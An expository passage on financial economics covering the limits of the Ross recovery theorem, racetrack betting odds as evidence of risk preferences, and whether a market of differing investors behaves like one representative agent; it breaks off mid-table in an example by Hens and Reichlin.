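Suppose consumption either grows by 5 percent or shrinks by 5 percent each year, with equal probability whatever happened the year before. The representative investor knows these odds and has power utility with a risk aversion of 10. She is just impatient enough to make the riskless rate zero. She values a dollar after a bad year $(1.05/0.95)^{10}$, or 2.7, times as much as a dollar after a good year. The state prices are therefore 0.73 for a bad year and 0.27 for a good one.

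An economist who treats "bad year" and "good year" as the two states will find the same pair of prices in both rows of her matrix, because last year's growth has no effect on next year's. The riskless rate is zero in both states. Recovery therefore gives a flat kernel, and the recovered probabilities are just the risk-neutral ones:

| | True value | Recovered value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a bad year | 50% | 73% |
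| Kernel for a bad year | 1.46 | 1 |
| Kernel for a good year | 0.54 | 1 |
| Risk aversion | 10 | 0 |
| Expected growth of consumption | 0% | −2.3% |
| Chance of ten bad years in a row | 0.1% | 4.4% |

The economist mistakes a very risk-averse investor with correct beliefs for a pessimistic investor who is indifferent to risk. Her model still fits every price exactly, at every maturity.

The error comes from treating all bad years alike. Under Ross's restriction, the kernel equals $\delta$ whenever the economy stays in the same state, so a second bad year in a row would not make a dollar any more valuable. For this investor, however, it takes away another 5 percent of her consumption and raises the value of a dollar by two thirds. In this economy, $h$ is 1.46 for a bad year and 0.54 for a good one. The recovered probabilities therefore exaggerate the chance of ten bad years in a row by a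 factor of about 45, which is the factor of 1.46 compounded over the decade.

Ross found a version of this problem himself. When he let consumption grow at random rates that did not depend on the current state, the equations had infinitely many solutions and he could not determine the average growth rate. He conjectured that the solution would be unique again if marginal utility had an upper limit, and suggested cutting off extreme outcomes at different points to check whether the results were stable.

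Since nothing real grows or shrinks without limit, one could try to rescue the theorem by treating the level of consumption as the state and giving it a distant floor and ceiling. Ross's assumptions then hold, and recovery gives the right answer. But at every level in between, the equations are the same as in the growth economy and allow many answers. Only the prices at the floor and ceiling rule out the wrong ones, and the economy might not reach either for centuries. Borovička and colleagues also consider replacing permanent shocks with very persistent ones, and conclude that the identification of beliefs becomes tenuous.

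### How large the missing component might be

Recursive utility can produce a martingale component even without permanent shocks. An investor with such preferences, as in Bansal and Yaron's long-run-risk model, cares about news of the future as well as current consumption. Borovička and colleagues give an example in which these preferences violate Ross's restriction even though consumption always returns to its trend. Ross had stated in a footnote that they satisfy it. If the investor's risk aversion is above one, the recovered probabilities are too high for states in which her prospects are poor.

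They also calculated the recovered probabilities for a standard version of the long-run-risk model. These were very close to the risk-neutral probabilities and far from the true ones, so recovery removed almost none of the adjustment for risk. The error can therefore be large, though its size in real markets depends on whether the model is right.

Bond returns provide more direct evidence. If there were no martingale component, the pricing kernel would be the reciprocal of the return on a bond with a very distant maturity. Investors would then have to believe that no other investment had a higher expected log return than that bond. American shares have outperformed bonds over a long period, so investors would have to have been persistently too pessimistic about shares. Bakshi and colleagues (2018) estimated the martingale component from options on Treasury bond futures and found that it varies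 over time, whereas Ross's restriction requires it to be constant.

### Comparing recovered probabilities with returns

In *Does the Ross recovery theorem work empirically?*, Jackwerth and Menner (2020) used S&P 500 options to test whether the theorem is useful even if it rests on a false assumption. On each of 380 monthly dates from April 1986 to December 2017, they recovered a probability distribution for the next month's return. They then checked which percentiles of these distributions the actual returns fell in, as Bliss and Panigirtzoglou had done. Four statistical tests strongly rejected the recovered distributions. The recovered averages and variances also did not predict later returns and volatility.

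Two simple alternatives passed the same tests. One converted state prices into probabilities using power utility, and the other was the distribution of returns over the previous five years.

The rejection could mean that the method correctly recovered investors' mistaken beliefs. That explanation is less attractive because the power-utility benchmark can account for the same prices and returns with ordinary risk aversion and correct beliefs.

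The estimates also look implausible. Jackwerth and Menner's 2017 draft used 223 dates between 1996 and 2014. When state prices were required only to be positive, the matrix estimated for 17 February 2010 implied riskless rates for a single month that ranged from −92 percent in some states to 165 percent in others. Today's option prices contain little information about prices in states far from the current one, so the fitting procedure could assign them almost any value.

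Jackwerth and Menner then required the monthly riskless rate to lie between 0 and about 11 percent in every state, which is still a very wide range. The recovered kernels became almost flat, because a recovered kernel cannot slope much unless interest rates differ greatly between states. In the two-state example, likewise, a dollar was worth more in a bust only because the riskless rate was higher there. With nearly flat kernels, the recovered distributions were too close to the risk-neutral ones to produce a realistic premium on shares.

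In the draft, Jackwerth and Menner also examined whether errors in option prices could explain the failure. They simulated returns from an economy in which a given version of recovery was exactly right, then added random errors to the option data, typically half the gap between buying and selling prices. A correct model should pass the test 95 percent of the time. The unconstrained version passed only 15 percent of the time, so it would probably fail on real data even if Ross's theory were true. The constrained versions still passed more than 90 percent of the time, so noise of this size cannot explain why they fail on real data.

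Another difficulty is the assumption that the price of a move never changes. Matrices fitted under this assumption missed the implied volatilities of one-year options by 5 to 6.5 percentage points on average. Smoothing the option prices directly gave errors of 0.4 points.

In the published paper, the tests failed to reject one version, which used a machine-learning technique that pushes the estimated prices towards zero. Jackwerth and Menner attribute this to very noisy probabilities, which are hard to reject, and to a U-shaped kernel that the technique produces mechanically. When they added reasonable economic constraints, the tests rejected this version too.

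### Generalized recovery

*Generalized recovery* (Jensen, Lando and Pedersen, 2019) drops the assumption that the price of a move stays the same over time, but keeps Ross's restriction on the kernel. It likens prices in states the economy is not in to prices in parallel universes, and uses only prices from the current state, at several maturities.

Suppose there are $S$ states and $T$ maturities. Each maturity gives $S$ price equations but adds only $S-1$ unknown probabilities, which leaves $T$ equations in total. These must determine $S-1$ relative marginal utilities and $\delta$, or $S$ unknowns. Their method can therefore generally recover beliefs and preferences if there are at least as many maturities as states.

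Most standard models with growth never have enough maturities for recovery. Each additional period lets consumption reach a new highest and a new lowest level, so the number of states increases faster than the number of maturities. Jensen and colleagues thus reach much the same conclusion as Borovička and colleagues, without using a martingale component. They consider avoiding it an advantage, because economists can define it only over an infinite horizon and never observe prices that far ahead.

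To allow for growth, they describe marginal utility with a few parameters instead of a separate number for each state. This works in Mehra and Prescott's artificial economy, where growth in one year affects the odds for the next, but it fails when growth is independent from year to year, because longer maturities then add no information. In the example above, an investor with a risk aversion of about 6, a discount factor of 0.90, and a belief that the chance of a bad year is 60 percent would pay the same prices as the true investor at every maturity. The method at least shows that many combinations of beliefs and preferences fit the prices, whereas Ross's restriction selects the one with no risk aversion.

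Jensen and colleagues applied their method to S&P 500 options from 1996 to 2015. Their four ways of recovering expected returns gave substantially different results. The recovered expected returns predicted actual returns only weakly, while the recovered volatilities predicted actual volatility much better. But option prices contain a good deal of information about volatility even without any adjustment for risk, which makes the volatility result less impressive. Jackwerth and Menner report that Jensen and colleagues' own test also rejected the recovered distributions. Jensen and colleagues point out that such a rejection might be due to their choice of states and options rather than the general method.

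Other researchers have extended Ross's theorem to economies with a continuous range of states. In these economies the equations can have several positive solutions, so choosing one requires another condition. *The Martin Integral Representation of Markovian Pricing Kernels* (2015) proves that recovery is possible if the state keeps returning to where it has been. If the state can drift away and never return, recovery requires further choices that prices do not determine. When there are several state variables, at least one usually drifts in this way.

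Recent work treats the theorem as one method among several. *Equivalent Behavioural Martingale Measure* (2026) describes it as complementary to methods like Jackwerth's, which estimate the physical probabilities separately. *The Physical Crash Frontier* (2026) cites Borovička and colleagues for the lesson that an economist must impose some explicit restriction. It chooses a benchmark kernel and calculates bounds on the probability of a crash rather than a single number.

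### What the recovered probabilities are good for

Some researchers still use recovery to obtain physical probabilities. *Interest rate derivatives in a CTMC setting* (2024) does so in a model where interest rates jump between a finite number of levels. An investor can use the model to price and hedge derivatives without these probabilities, but needs them to choose a good strategy. The results depend on Ross's restriction, which the model assumes.

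Hansen and Scheinkman had used the same Perron–Frobenius calculation in 2009 for a different purpose, and did not interpret the resulting probabilities as anyone's beliefs. Borovička and colleagues call them long-term risk-neutral probabilities, because they incorporate the price of long-run risk as ordinary risk-neutral probabilities incorporate the price of one-period risk. They are also consistent across horizons. Two-year state prices give the same two-year probabilities as compounding the probabilities from one-year prices, which is not generally true of ordinary risk-neutral probabilities when interest rates vary.

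Comparing the recovered probabilities with a separate estimate of the true ones shows how much extra return investors demand for risks that accumulate. In the independent-growth economy, some claims pay in proportion to consumption a hundred years from now. At today's price, such a claim has an expected return of 2.4 percent a year under the true probabilities, while riskless debt returns nothing. Under the recovered probabilities, consumption shrinks by an average of 2.3 percent a year, and the claim's expected return is zero. The difference between the true and recovered growth rates reflects the premium for long-run risk.

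Prices of long-term bonds are probably a better source for this purpose than index options. Ross's method is supposed to estimate the part of the kernel without the martingale component, and the return on very long-term bonds reveals that part. In a draft, Jackwerth and Menner compared the kernels they recovered from index options with an estimate of this part from 30-year Treasury bond futures, and found almost no relationship.

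## Racetrack odds: risk preferences from aggregate bets

Stock market crashes are too rare for anyone to measure their probability, so inferring investors' attitudes to risk from option prices depends on a disputed estimate of that probability. Horse races are easier to study because there are tens of thousands a year, each with a clear winner within minutes. Economists can count how often horses at given odds win, and they have used racetrack odds to estimate bettors' attitudes to risk since the 1960s. In 2019 economists proved that, under certain conditions, the odds also reveal how these attitudes differ between bettors, even without data on individual bets.

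### Odds as prices

American racetracks use parimutuel betting. All the money bet on which horse will win goes into a pool, the track keeps a share (usually about 18 percent), and the people who backed the winner divide the rest in proportion to their bets. If a horse attracts a share $s$ of the pool and the track takes $t$, each dollar bet on that horse pays

$$\frac{1-t}{s}$$

if it wins. With a take of 18 percent, a horse that attracts 48 percent of the pool pays about 1.70, and one that attracts 1.37 percent pays about 60. Bettors quote the profit instead of the payout, so a horse at 59 to 1 pays 60.

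A bet is a claim that pays in only one state. If a horse pays $1.70 per dollar bet, a claim to one dollar if it wins costs 1/1.70, or 59 cents. Rescaling these state prices to add up to one gives each horse's share of the pool, which is therefore its risk-neutral probability.

An economist can estimate physical probabilities by grouping horses by their odds and counting the winners. If horses that pay 60 have a 1 percent chance of winning, about 100 of every 10,000 will win, with a standard error of about 10. The estimate is an average for horses at those odds, so a particular horse may have a better or worse chance.

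The psychologist Griffith compared odds with results for 1,386 American races run in 1947. He found that favourites won more often than their odds implied and longshots less often, a pattern called the favourite-longshot bias. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite–Long Shot Bias*, measured it with data on 6.4 million starts by horses in the United States between 1992 and 2001. Bettors would have lost 5.5 percent of the money they staked if they bet on the favourite in every race, 23 percent if they bet at random, and about 61 percent if they bet on horses at 100 to 1 or longer. The bias also appears in Britain and Australia, but studies of races in Hong Kong and Japan did not find it.

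At the racetrack, bettors earn a lower average return on longshots than on safer bets. Risk-averse bettors should demand a higher return on longshots because they are the riskiest bets, just as shareholders seem to demand a higher return for holding shares.

### Convex utility or overweighted chances

Suppose a favourite wins 50 percent of the time and pays $1.70 per dollar bet, while a longshot wins 1 percent of the time and pays $60. The average return on a dollar is 85 cents for the favourite and 60 cents for the longshot. What would make a bettor indifferent between them?

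She may care more than proportionally about large payouts. Let $u$ be the value she puts on a payout, with zero for a losing bet. If she knows the true chances, indifference requires

$$0.5\,u(1.70) = 0.01\,u(60)$$

so a payout of 60 is worth 50 times as much to her as a payout of 1.70, although it is only 35 times larger. Her utility is convex. If it is a power of the payout, her risk aversion is about −0.1. In 1977 Ali estimated a value of −0.18 from 20,247 races.

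Alternatively, she may value money in proportion to its amount but treat the 1 percent chance as about 1.4 percent. The longshot then seems to return 85 cents, the same as the favourite. Or she may value money the same way, judge the chances correctly, and get 25 cents' worth of extra excitement from backing a longshot.

We cannot tell from these odds which explanation is right. A longer list of payouts and win frequencies would not help, because an economist could still fit it exactly by choosing either a utility for each payout or a distorted probability for each true one.

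### Estimating a representative bettor

Weitzman made an early estimate in 1965 from 12,000 races in New York. He imagined an average bettor, "Mr. Avmart", who was indifferent between horses at all odds, and found that this bettor's utility was convex.

Jullien and Salanié (2000), in *Estimating preferences under risk*, instead assumed that the representative bettor is indifferent between betting on any of the horses in a race. For any proposed utility function, the odds in a race imply each horse's chance of winning, because the chances must add up to one. They chose the function that made the actual winners of 34,443 British races most probable.

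This method can in principle separate utility from distorted probabilities, because the chance of winning at a given payout varies slightly with the other horses in the race. If the bettor maximises expected utility and a horse that pays 60 is one fiftieth as likely to win as one that pays 1.70, that ratio must hold in every race with such a pair, whereas it can change from race to race if she distorts probabilities. These differences are small, so the results depend heavily on which formulas the economist tries.

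Jullien and Salanié found that, among ordinary utility functions, a moderately risk-seeking one fitted best. They then let the bettor distort her chance of winning, with the remaining weight given to losing. The estimated distortion was close to zero, and only one of the formulas they tried fitted significantly better than expected utility. Next they used prospect theory, a psychological model of choice that allows separate distortions for gains and losses. The bettor still judged her chance of winning almost correctly but exaggerated her chance of losing. In one version, she treated a 50 percent chance of losing as 80 percent, and a 99 percent chance as 99.7 percent. This makes favourites look worse but hardly affects longshots.

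Jullien and Salanié acknowledge in a later survey, *Empirical Evidence on the Preferences of Racetrack Bettors* (2005), that a bettor who is indifferent to risk and enjoys backing unlikely winners could make the same choices as the bettor described above. Their data cannot distinguish the two. Charpin repeated the analysis with French bets from 2013 to 2015 and found that a model distorting only the chance of winning improved on expected utility, as did prospect theory.

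British bookmakers set the odds themselves, so the bias in Jullien and Salanié's data may also reflect the bookmakers' behaviour. *Risk Aversion and Favourite-Longshot Bias in a Competitive Fixed-Odds Betting Market* (Whelan, 2024) gives a model in which risk-averse bookmakers offer worse odds on longshots to reduce their own risk. In this model, the bias appears even though bettors are right on average about the horses' chances.

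### Bets on more than one horse

Snowberg and Wolfers looked for bets that people who love risk would price differently from people who misperceive the odds. An exacta pays if the bettor names the first two horses in the right order. A quinella pays if she names them in either order, and a trifecta pays if she names the first three in the right order.

Bets on a 4-to-1 horse to win and on a 9-to-1 horse to win both lose about 18 percent on average, so bettors do not seem to overrate one much more than the other. An exacta, here a bet that the 4-to-1 horse finishes first and the 9-to-1 horse second, pays about 39 to 1. Someone who loves large payouts should be as keen on this exacta as on a single horse at 39 to 1. Ignoring the track's take, Snowberg and Wolfers calculate that she would accept those odds on a bet that wins only once in 54 times. Such exactas actually won about once in 40 times.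 We would expect this if bettors judge each horse's finish separately, since neither finish is unlikely enough for them to overrate it much.

Snowberg and Wolfers estimated a utility function and a set of distorted probabilities from ordinary win bets, then used each to predict the prices of the combined bets:

| Bet | Average error, love of risk | Average error, misperceived odds | How often misperceived odds came closer |
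|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta | 34% | 28% | 58% |
| Quinella | 39% | 36% | 54% |
| Trifecta | 100% | 57% | 71% |

The misperception model did better in every case, although its errors were still large. The results were similar when Snowberg and Wolfers changed how they estimated each horse's chance of coming second. They also compared the prices of exactas and quinellas on the same two horses, which imply how likely each horse was to have beaten the other. The misperception model's predictions were positively correlated with the actual order of finish, and the risk-love model's were negatively correlated.

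The test assumes that bettors judge the steps separately. If they worked out the overall chance of an exacta and then distorted it, the misperception model would predict the same prices as the risk-love model. The results therefore count against any theory in which bettors care only about the overall chance and the payout, including some theories of misperception. They don't prove that anyone holds a false belief. As Snowberg and Wolfers point out, a bettor may know the odds and still value gambles as if small chances were larger. Economists have proposed similar overweighting to explain option prices.

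### Recovering preferences that differ between bettors

A representative bettor must be indifferent between all the horses in a race, although real bettors usually prefer one. In *From Aggregate Betting Data to Individual Risk Preferences*, Chiappori, Salanié and colleagues (2019) let bettors differ and asked what can be inferred from the odds about the whole population.

In the model, each bettor places the same stake on one horse. She knows each horse's true chance of winning but may give it a distorted weight. Bettors differ along a single dimension, which ranks them from the most to the least cautious. The crucial assumption, called single crossing, is that if a bettor prefers the longer shot of any two horses, every less cautious bettor does too.

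Single crossing means that the most cautious bettors back the favourite, the next most cautious back the second favourite, and so on. Here is an example with three horses and a take of 18 percent:

| Horse | Share of the pool | Payout per dollar | Chance of winning | Average return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 50% | 1.64 | 52% | 0.85 |
| Second favourite | 30% | 2.73 | 30% | 0.82 |
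| Longshot | 20% | 4.10 | 18% | 0.74 |

The most cautious half of the bettors choose the favourite. The bettor in the middle of the ranking by caution must therefore be indifferent between the favourite, with a 52 percent chance of returning 1.64, and the second favourite, with a 30 percent chance of returning 2.73. The bettor less cautious than 80 percent of the crowd must likewise be indifferent between the second favourite and the longshot. We can therefore use the market shares to identify which bettor's preferences each comparison reveals.

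Chiappori and colleagues describe these preferences with an index that they call the normalized fear of ruin. It is the percentage by which the payout must rise to make up for a 1 percent fall in the chance of winning:

$$-\frac{\partial \log(\text{payout})}{\partial \log(\text{chance of winning})}$$

where the bettor is equally satisfied before and after the change. The index is 1 for someone indifferent to risk and lower for someone who accepts a worse average return on a longer shot. In the example, it averages about 0.93 for the middle bettor and 0.79 for the less cautious one.

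One race gives only a few such comparisons, but in other races the middle bettor is indifferent between horses at other odds, so each race adds to what we know about her. Chiappori and colleagues prove that if the races vary enough, the odds and win probabilities determine the preferences of bettors at almost every point in the ranking, without any assumed formula for utility. The exceptions are the most cautious bettors. If no race has more than twelve horses, the favourite always attracts at least a twelfth of the money, so the most cautious twelfth of bettors always back it and are never indifferent between two horses.

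The data can also contradict the model. For example, if bettors maximise expected utility, a given bettor's index can depend on the payout but not on the chance of winning.

### What the American data showed

Chiappori and colleagues used American races from 2001. They assumed the mix of bettors was the same in every race, so they kept only races run on weekdays at urban tracks, which left 26,525 races and 216,802 horses. Like Jullien and Salanié, they looked for the preferences that made the actual winners most probable, but they used much more flexible formulas.

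The table gives the best model of each kind. Fit is twice the gain in log-likelihood over a model in which everyone is indifferent to risk. The last column is the fit minus a penalty of about 10 for each parameter.

| Model | Parameters | Fit | Fit after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, identical bettors | 2 | 70.3 | 49.9 |
| Expected utility, different bettors | 3 | 87.3 | 56.7 |
| Distorted probabilities only | 2 | 50.1 | 29.7 |
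| Curved utility and distorted probabilities | 2 | 81.6 | 61.2 |
| General model, identical bettors | 1 | 83.3 | 73.1 |

The general model lets payouts and probabilities interact in ways the other models do not. Chiappori and colleagues conclude that expected utility fits very poorly and that distorted probabilities are crucial. The table alone is less decisive, because expected utility with bettors who differ fits best before the penalty for extra parameters. It falls behind the general model after the penalty because it needs three parameters and the general model needs one. Distorted probabilities without curved utility do worst, so the two seem to matter together.

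A stronger reason to doubt the expected-utility estimates is that they violate single crossing for more than half of the bettors who are indifferent between two horses. This means that either expected utility is wrong or bettors differ in more than one way.

Chiappori and colleagues proved that aggregate odds can reveal how preferences are distributed across bettors. In their own data, however, allowing preferences to differ did not improve the general model enough to justify the extra parameters, so in their preferred model all bettors had the same preferences. They caution that the data may not be rich enough to show whether preferences differ.

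The theorem also assumes that the economist knows which options bettors have. In the model they pick one horse to win, but at a real track they can also buy exactas and trifectas, vary their stakes or sit out a race. An extension covers sitting out, but it is an open question whether the method can handle stakes that depend on the odds. Even if every assumption holds, the estimates combine a bettor's taste for risk with the effects of her wealth and the other risks she faces, and they describe only people who bet on horses.

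### Bettors who disagree about the horses

The assumption that all bettors know the true chances rules out another explanation of the bias, which is that bettors disagree about those chances. Gandhi and Serrano-Padial (2015), in *Does Belief Heterogeneity Explain Asset Prices*, argue that such disagreement will produce the bias even if bettors don't care about risk.

Suppose a longshot has a 0.9 percent chance of winning a two-horse race, and the track takes no cut. Ninety-nine bettors know the true chance, and one thinks it is a little above 1 percent. If each bets a dollar, the optimist backs the longshot and everyone else backs the favourite. The longshot then has 1 percent of the pool and pays $100 for each dollar bet if it wins, so a bet on it loses 10 percent on average. Someone who thinks a longshot is overpriced can only bet on its rivals, so a few optimists are enough to lower its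 return.

An economist who fitted a representative bettor to these odds would conclude that the bettor loves risk or overweights small chances, although 99 of the 100 bettors do neither. *Parallax and Tax* (2019) similarly attributes the bias to some bettors believing the predicted odds the track publishes before betting.

In a 2012 draft, Gandhi and Serrano-Padial fitted their model to data from about 176,000 North American races. They estimated that about 70 percent of bettors had nearly correct beliefs, while the beliefs of the other 30 percent varied widely. This model fitted better than one in which bettors differ in their taste for risk, and better than one with a representative bettor who has prospect-theory preferences.

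They also compared maiden races, for horses that have never won, with other races, where bettors have more information about the horses. Both are usually run at the same track on the same day, so the bettors should have similar preferences. Yet the bias was much stronger in maiden races. The average return per dollar, after the track's take, ranged from 0.05 for extreme longshots to 0.96 for heavy favourites in maiden races, and from 0.45 to 0.89 in other races. To match these returns, the prospect-theory bettor would have to distort her chance of losing much more in maiden races. In the disagreement model, the proportions of the two types stay almost the same and only the spread of their beliefs changes. A preference-based theory could still explain the difference if people distort probabilities more when they know less about them.

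Disagreement about individual horses would undermine the method of Chiappori and colleagues. Two equally cautious people may back different longshots because they have heard different rumours, so ranking bettors by caution could not predict who bets on which horse. Such disagreement might explain some of the violations of single crossing in the estimates, but the pool records only how much money each horse attracted, not why people bet on it.

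## Whether a market has a utility function

One optimist among a hundred racetrack bettors can make the whole crowd look fond of risk. Share and option prices also come from many people who differ, yet most estimates of investors' risk aversion describe a single representative investor. Economists have proved several theorems about when a group chooses as one person would. AI alignment researchers reached the same question through an argument that any system nobody can exploit must be maximising a utility function. Financial markets are very hard to exploit, so by this argument they seem to have a utility function.

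### When a group chooses like one person

In 1953 Gorman worked out when a group's total demand depends only on its total income and not on who receives it. If we move a dollar from one person to another, total demand stays the same only if the second person buys exactly what the first gives up. For this to hold for any two people, everyone must spend an extra dollar in the same way. We can then treat the group as one consumer who has all the income. The condition fails if, say, poor people spend more of an extra dollar on food than rich people do.

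Investors satisfy a version of this condition if they have the same beliefs and the same power utility. They all hold the same mix of assets, and richer investors hold more of it. If consumers also differ in how impatient they are, Koulovatianos shows that a representative consumer exists only if they all have exponential utility. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, require the representative's preferences to have the same structure as those of the people she represents. Such a representative exists only if everyone's utility is linear in what they receive, which for investors would mean indifference to risk.

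Constantinides (1982), in *Intertemporal Asset Pricing with Heterogeneous Consumers and without Demand Aggregation*, obtained a representative investor without Gorman's condition. The result needs complete markets, in which investors can trade claims on every state. After they have finished trading, nobody can gain unless someone else loses. The outcome is therefore the one that a planner would choose to maximise some weighted sum of the investors' utilities. If everyone has the same beliefs, the best the planner can do with total wealth $W$ is

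$$U(W) = \max \sum_i \omega_i\,u_i(w_i) \quad \text{where} \quad \sum_i w_i = W$$

Here $w_i$ is the wealth that investor $i$ receives, $u_i$ is her utility function and $\omega_i$ is her weight. An investor with the utility function $U$ who owned the whole market would not want to trade at the observed prices. If all the real investors are risk-averse, this hypothetical investor is too.

The weights depend on how rich each investor is, so $U$ can change when wealth moves between investors. Kirman (1992) objects in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* that such a representative matches the group only at the current equilibrium. He cites a study of margin requirements, which limit how much investors can borrow to buy shares. A new requirement affects only some investors, so the representative who fits the market before the change no longer fits it afterwards. Leisen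 (2020) adds that the representative's utility function may depend on the time horizon, so a representative who fits this month's prices may not fit the whole path of prices.

Without such special conditions, economists can say very little about how a group will choose. Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu showed this in the 1970s by studying excess demand, which is what people want to own at given prices minus what they already have. The total excess demand of ordinary consumers changes continuously with prices and depends only on relative prices, and the value of what people want to buy equals the value of what they want to sell. Debreu proved that any function with these three properties is the total excess demand of some group of ordinary consumers, as long as no price is too close to zero. A group might therefore buy one bundle of goods when it could afford a second, and later buy the second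 when it could afford the first, which no consistent individual would do.

Kirman and Koch proved that the result holds even when everyone has identical preferences and almost the same income. Differences between people can help. In a 1991 example by Grandmont, preferences are so spread out that total demand is well behaved even if individuals are rational only in staying within their budgets.

### A representative who prefers what everyone rejects

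Even a representative whose choices always match the group's may have preferences that nobody in the group shares. Kirman describes a numerical example that Jerison constructed in 1984, in which two people receive fixed shares of total income. The representative prefers situation *a* to situation *b*, although both people prefer *b* to *a*.

The representative's purchases are the sum of the group's, yet she can prefer *a* to *b* when everyone in the group prefers *b* to *a*. A direct comparison can't produce this disagreement, because if the group could have afforded its *b* purchases in *a*, at least one person could have afforded her own part of them and must have turned it down, which means she prefers *a*. But the representative can also rank *a* and *b* through a third situation, *c*. Suppose one person ranks the three *b*, *a*, *c*, from best to worst, and another ranks them *c*, *b*,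 *a*. The group's purchases may agree with the first person about *a* and *c*, and with the second about *c* and *b*. A representative who fits those purchases prefers *a* to *c* and *c* to *b*, so if she is consistent she prefers *a* to *b*.

Kirman concludes that economists can't use the representative agent's utility to judge whether a policy makes people better off. He also points out that any test of a representative-agent model tests both the hypothesis that people have the assumed preferences and the hypothesis that one person can stand in for all of them. When Hansen and Singleton's model of consumption and share returns failed its statistical tests, the second hypothesis may have been the false one.

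A simulation suggests how badly treating an economy as a single household can mislead. An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, built an artificial economy of different households that cannot fully insure themselves or freely vary their hours of work. They then looked for a single household whose decisions would explain the economy's total employment, consumption and wages. That household's utility function had to be unstable or non-concave, as it often is when economists fit one to actual US data.

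### Two investors who never change their minds

Suppose two investors with log utility start with equal wealth, and each year brings either a boom or a bust. The first investor always puts the chance of a boom at 80 percent, and the second always puts it at 40 percent. An investor with log utility spends a share of her wealth on each state equal to the probability she gives it. In the first year, the two together therefore spend 60 percent of their wealth on boom claims, the same share as a single log investor who puts the chance of a boom at 60 percent.

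If a boom follows, the first investor collects twice as much as the second, because she bought twice as many boom claims. She now has two thirds of the wealth, and her opinion counts for more in next year's prices:

| What has happened | First investor's share of wealth | Chance of a boom implied by prices |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 60% |
| A boom | 67% | 67% |
| A bust | 25% | 50% |
| One of each | 40% | 56% |

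Neither investor changed her mind, but an economist who saw only the prices would think investors had become more optimistic after the boom and more pessimistic after the bust.

A single log investor would produce exactly these prices if she began by giving the two opinions equal chances of being right and then updated by Bayes' rule. Her probability for the first opinion would always equal the first investor's share of wealth. But wealth can also change for reasons that carry no information. If the first investor gave half of her initial wealth to charity, the implied chance of a boom would fall from 60 to 53 percent, and learning could not explain the change.

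The transfer of wealth doesn't always improve prices either. If the true chance of a boom is 60 percent, the initial prices are right. But the second investor's wealth grows slightly faster on average, so over thousands of years she would probably end up with nearly everything, and the implied chance would settle near 40 percent. Martin and Papadimitriou build a fuller model on the same principle in *Sentiment and Speculation in a Market with Heterogeneous Beliefs*. Their investors have stable beliefs and risk aversion, but those who were right in hindsight become relatively wealthy.

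When investors agree about the odds but differ in risk aversion, changes in the distribution of wealth alter the risk aversion that an economist would infer. If $s_i$ is investor $i$'s share of total consumption and $\gamma_i$ is her risk aversion, the representative's risk aversion $\gamma$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\gamma} = \sum_i \frac{s_i}{\gamma_i}$$

Suppose investors with a risk aversion of 1 account for half of all consumption, and investors with a risk aversion of 4 account for the other half. The representative investor's risk aversion is then 1.6. The less risk-averse investors hold more stock, so they gain most when the market rises. If their share of consumption rises to 60 percent, the representative investor's risk aversion drops to about 1.4. If it falls to 40 percent after a crash, that risk aversion rises to about 1.8. Benninga and Mayshar, in *Heterogeneity and Option Pricing*,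 show that investors with constant but different risk aversions price assets like one investor who becomes less risk-averse as she gets richer. This produces some of the pattern that habit models attribute to a change in each person's preferences.

### Whether differences between investors explain the rising kernel

Several economists have asked whether such differences could also explain why the pricing kernel estimated from index options seems to rise over some range of returns. Differences in risk aversion alone can't explain it, because the formula above is a weighted harmonic average, so if every investor's risk aversion is positive, the representative's is too. Ziegler (2007), in *Why Does Implied Risk Aversion Smile?*, points out that these differences make the puzzle worse. Estimates of risk aversion often climb at high index levels, where the least risk-averse investors have the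 largest share of consumption and should pull the average down.

Differences in belief are more promising. In Ziegler's example, two equally important groups of investors all have a risk aversion of 2. If one group expects a return of 5 percent and the other 4 percent, an economist who uses the average of their beliefs will estimate risk aversion almost correctly. If the second group instead expects a loss of 10 percent, the same method gives values from −2 to about 4, depending on the level of the index. The economist would conclude that investors seek risk in some states, even though she had measured both groups' beliefs perfectly.

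Ziegler then fitted a model with three groups of investors to the state prices that Aït-Sahalia and Lo had estimated from S&P 500 options. The fit was almost perfect, with a risk aversion of about 3, but it required extraordinary beliefs. About 88 percent of investors expected an annual return of 7.9 percent, 10 percent expected a loss of 23 percent, and 1.4 percent expected a loss of 56 percent. This was partly because all three groups had to agree about volatility, so the model could account for the high price of crash insurance only if some investors expected a crash on average. A model in which everyone shares the same fear of a crash was no more plausible, since it implied a chance of more than 60 percent of at least one crash in a year.

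Cuesdeanu and Jackwerth make a related objection to models with only optimists and pessimists. Such models can produce a rising kernel because the combined distribution of beliefs has two peaks with a dip between them. Adding investors with moderate views can fill the dip and remove the rise. They also describe a model by Bakshi and Madan in which pessimists bet against the index and buy calls in case it rises. These investors lose money when the market rises, so they value a dollar highly then, which gives a U-shaped kernel.

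*Three Solutions to the Pricing Kernel Puzzle* (Hens and Reichlin, 2010) shows that if markets are complete, and investors are risk-averse and know the true odds, the kernel must fall as the market rises, however much investors differ in wealth or risk aversion. Each investor chooses to have less wealth in states where the kernel is higher, because a dollar there costs more relative to the state's odds. Their total wealth, which is the market, is therefore also lower in those states. Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu's result, which might seem to permit any pattern of prices, thus can't reconcile the standard model with a kernel that rises with the market.

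If the kernel really rises, at least one of the three assumptions must therefore be false. Hens and Reichlin doubt that it is risk aversion. They prove that an investor whose utility curves upward over some range will arrange her wealth so that it falls inside that range in at most one state, but the estimated rise covers many states.

If investors hold different beliefs, some consensus belief would always give the same prices if everyone held it, possibly after wealth is redistributed. The kernel falls when measured against that belief, so the estimated kernel can rise only if the consensus differs from the probabilities the economist uses. Hens and Reichlin therefore think that disagreement alone is a poor explanation for a rising kernel, and prefer a bias that most investors share, such as giving too much weight to extreme returns.

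Incomplete markets can produce a rise even when investors know the odds. Hens and Reichlin's example has two investors with log utility and three equally likely states. After trading, their wealth is:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First investor | 1.6 | 3.5 | 14.0 |
| Second investor | 28.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 29.6 | 7.0 | 15.5 |

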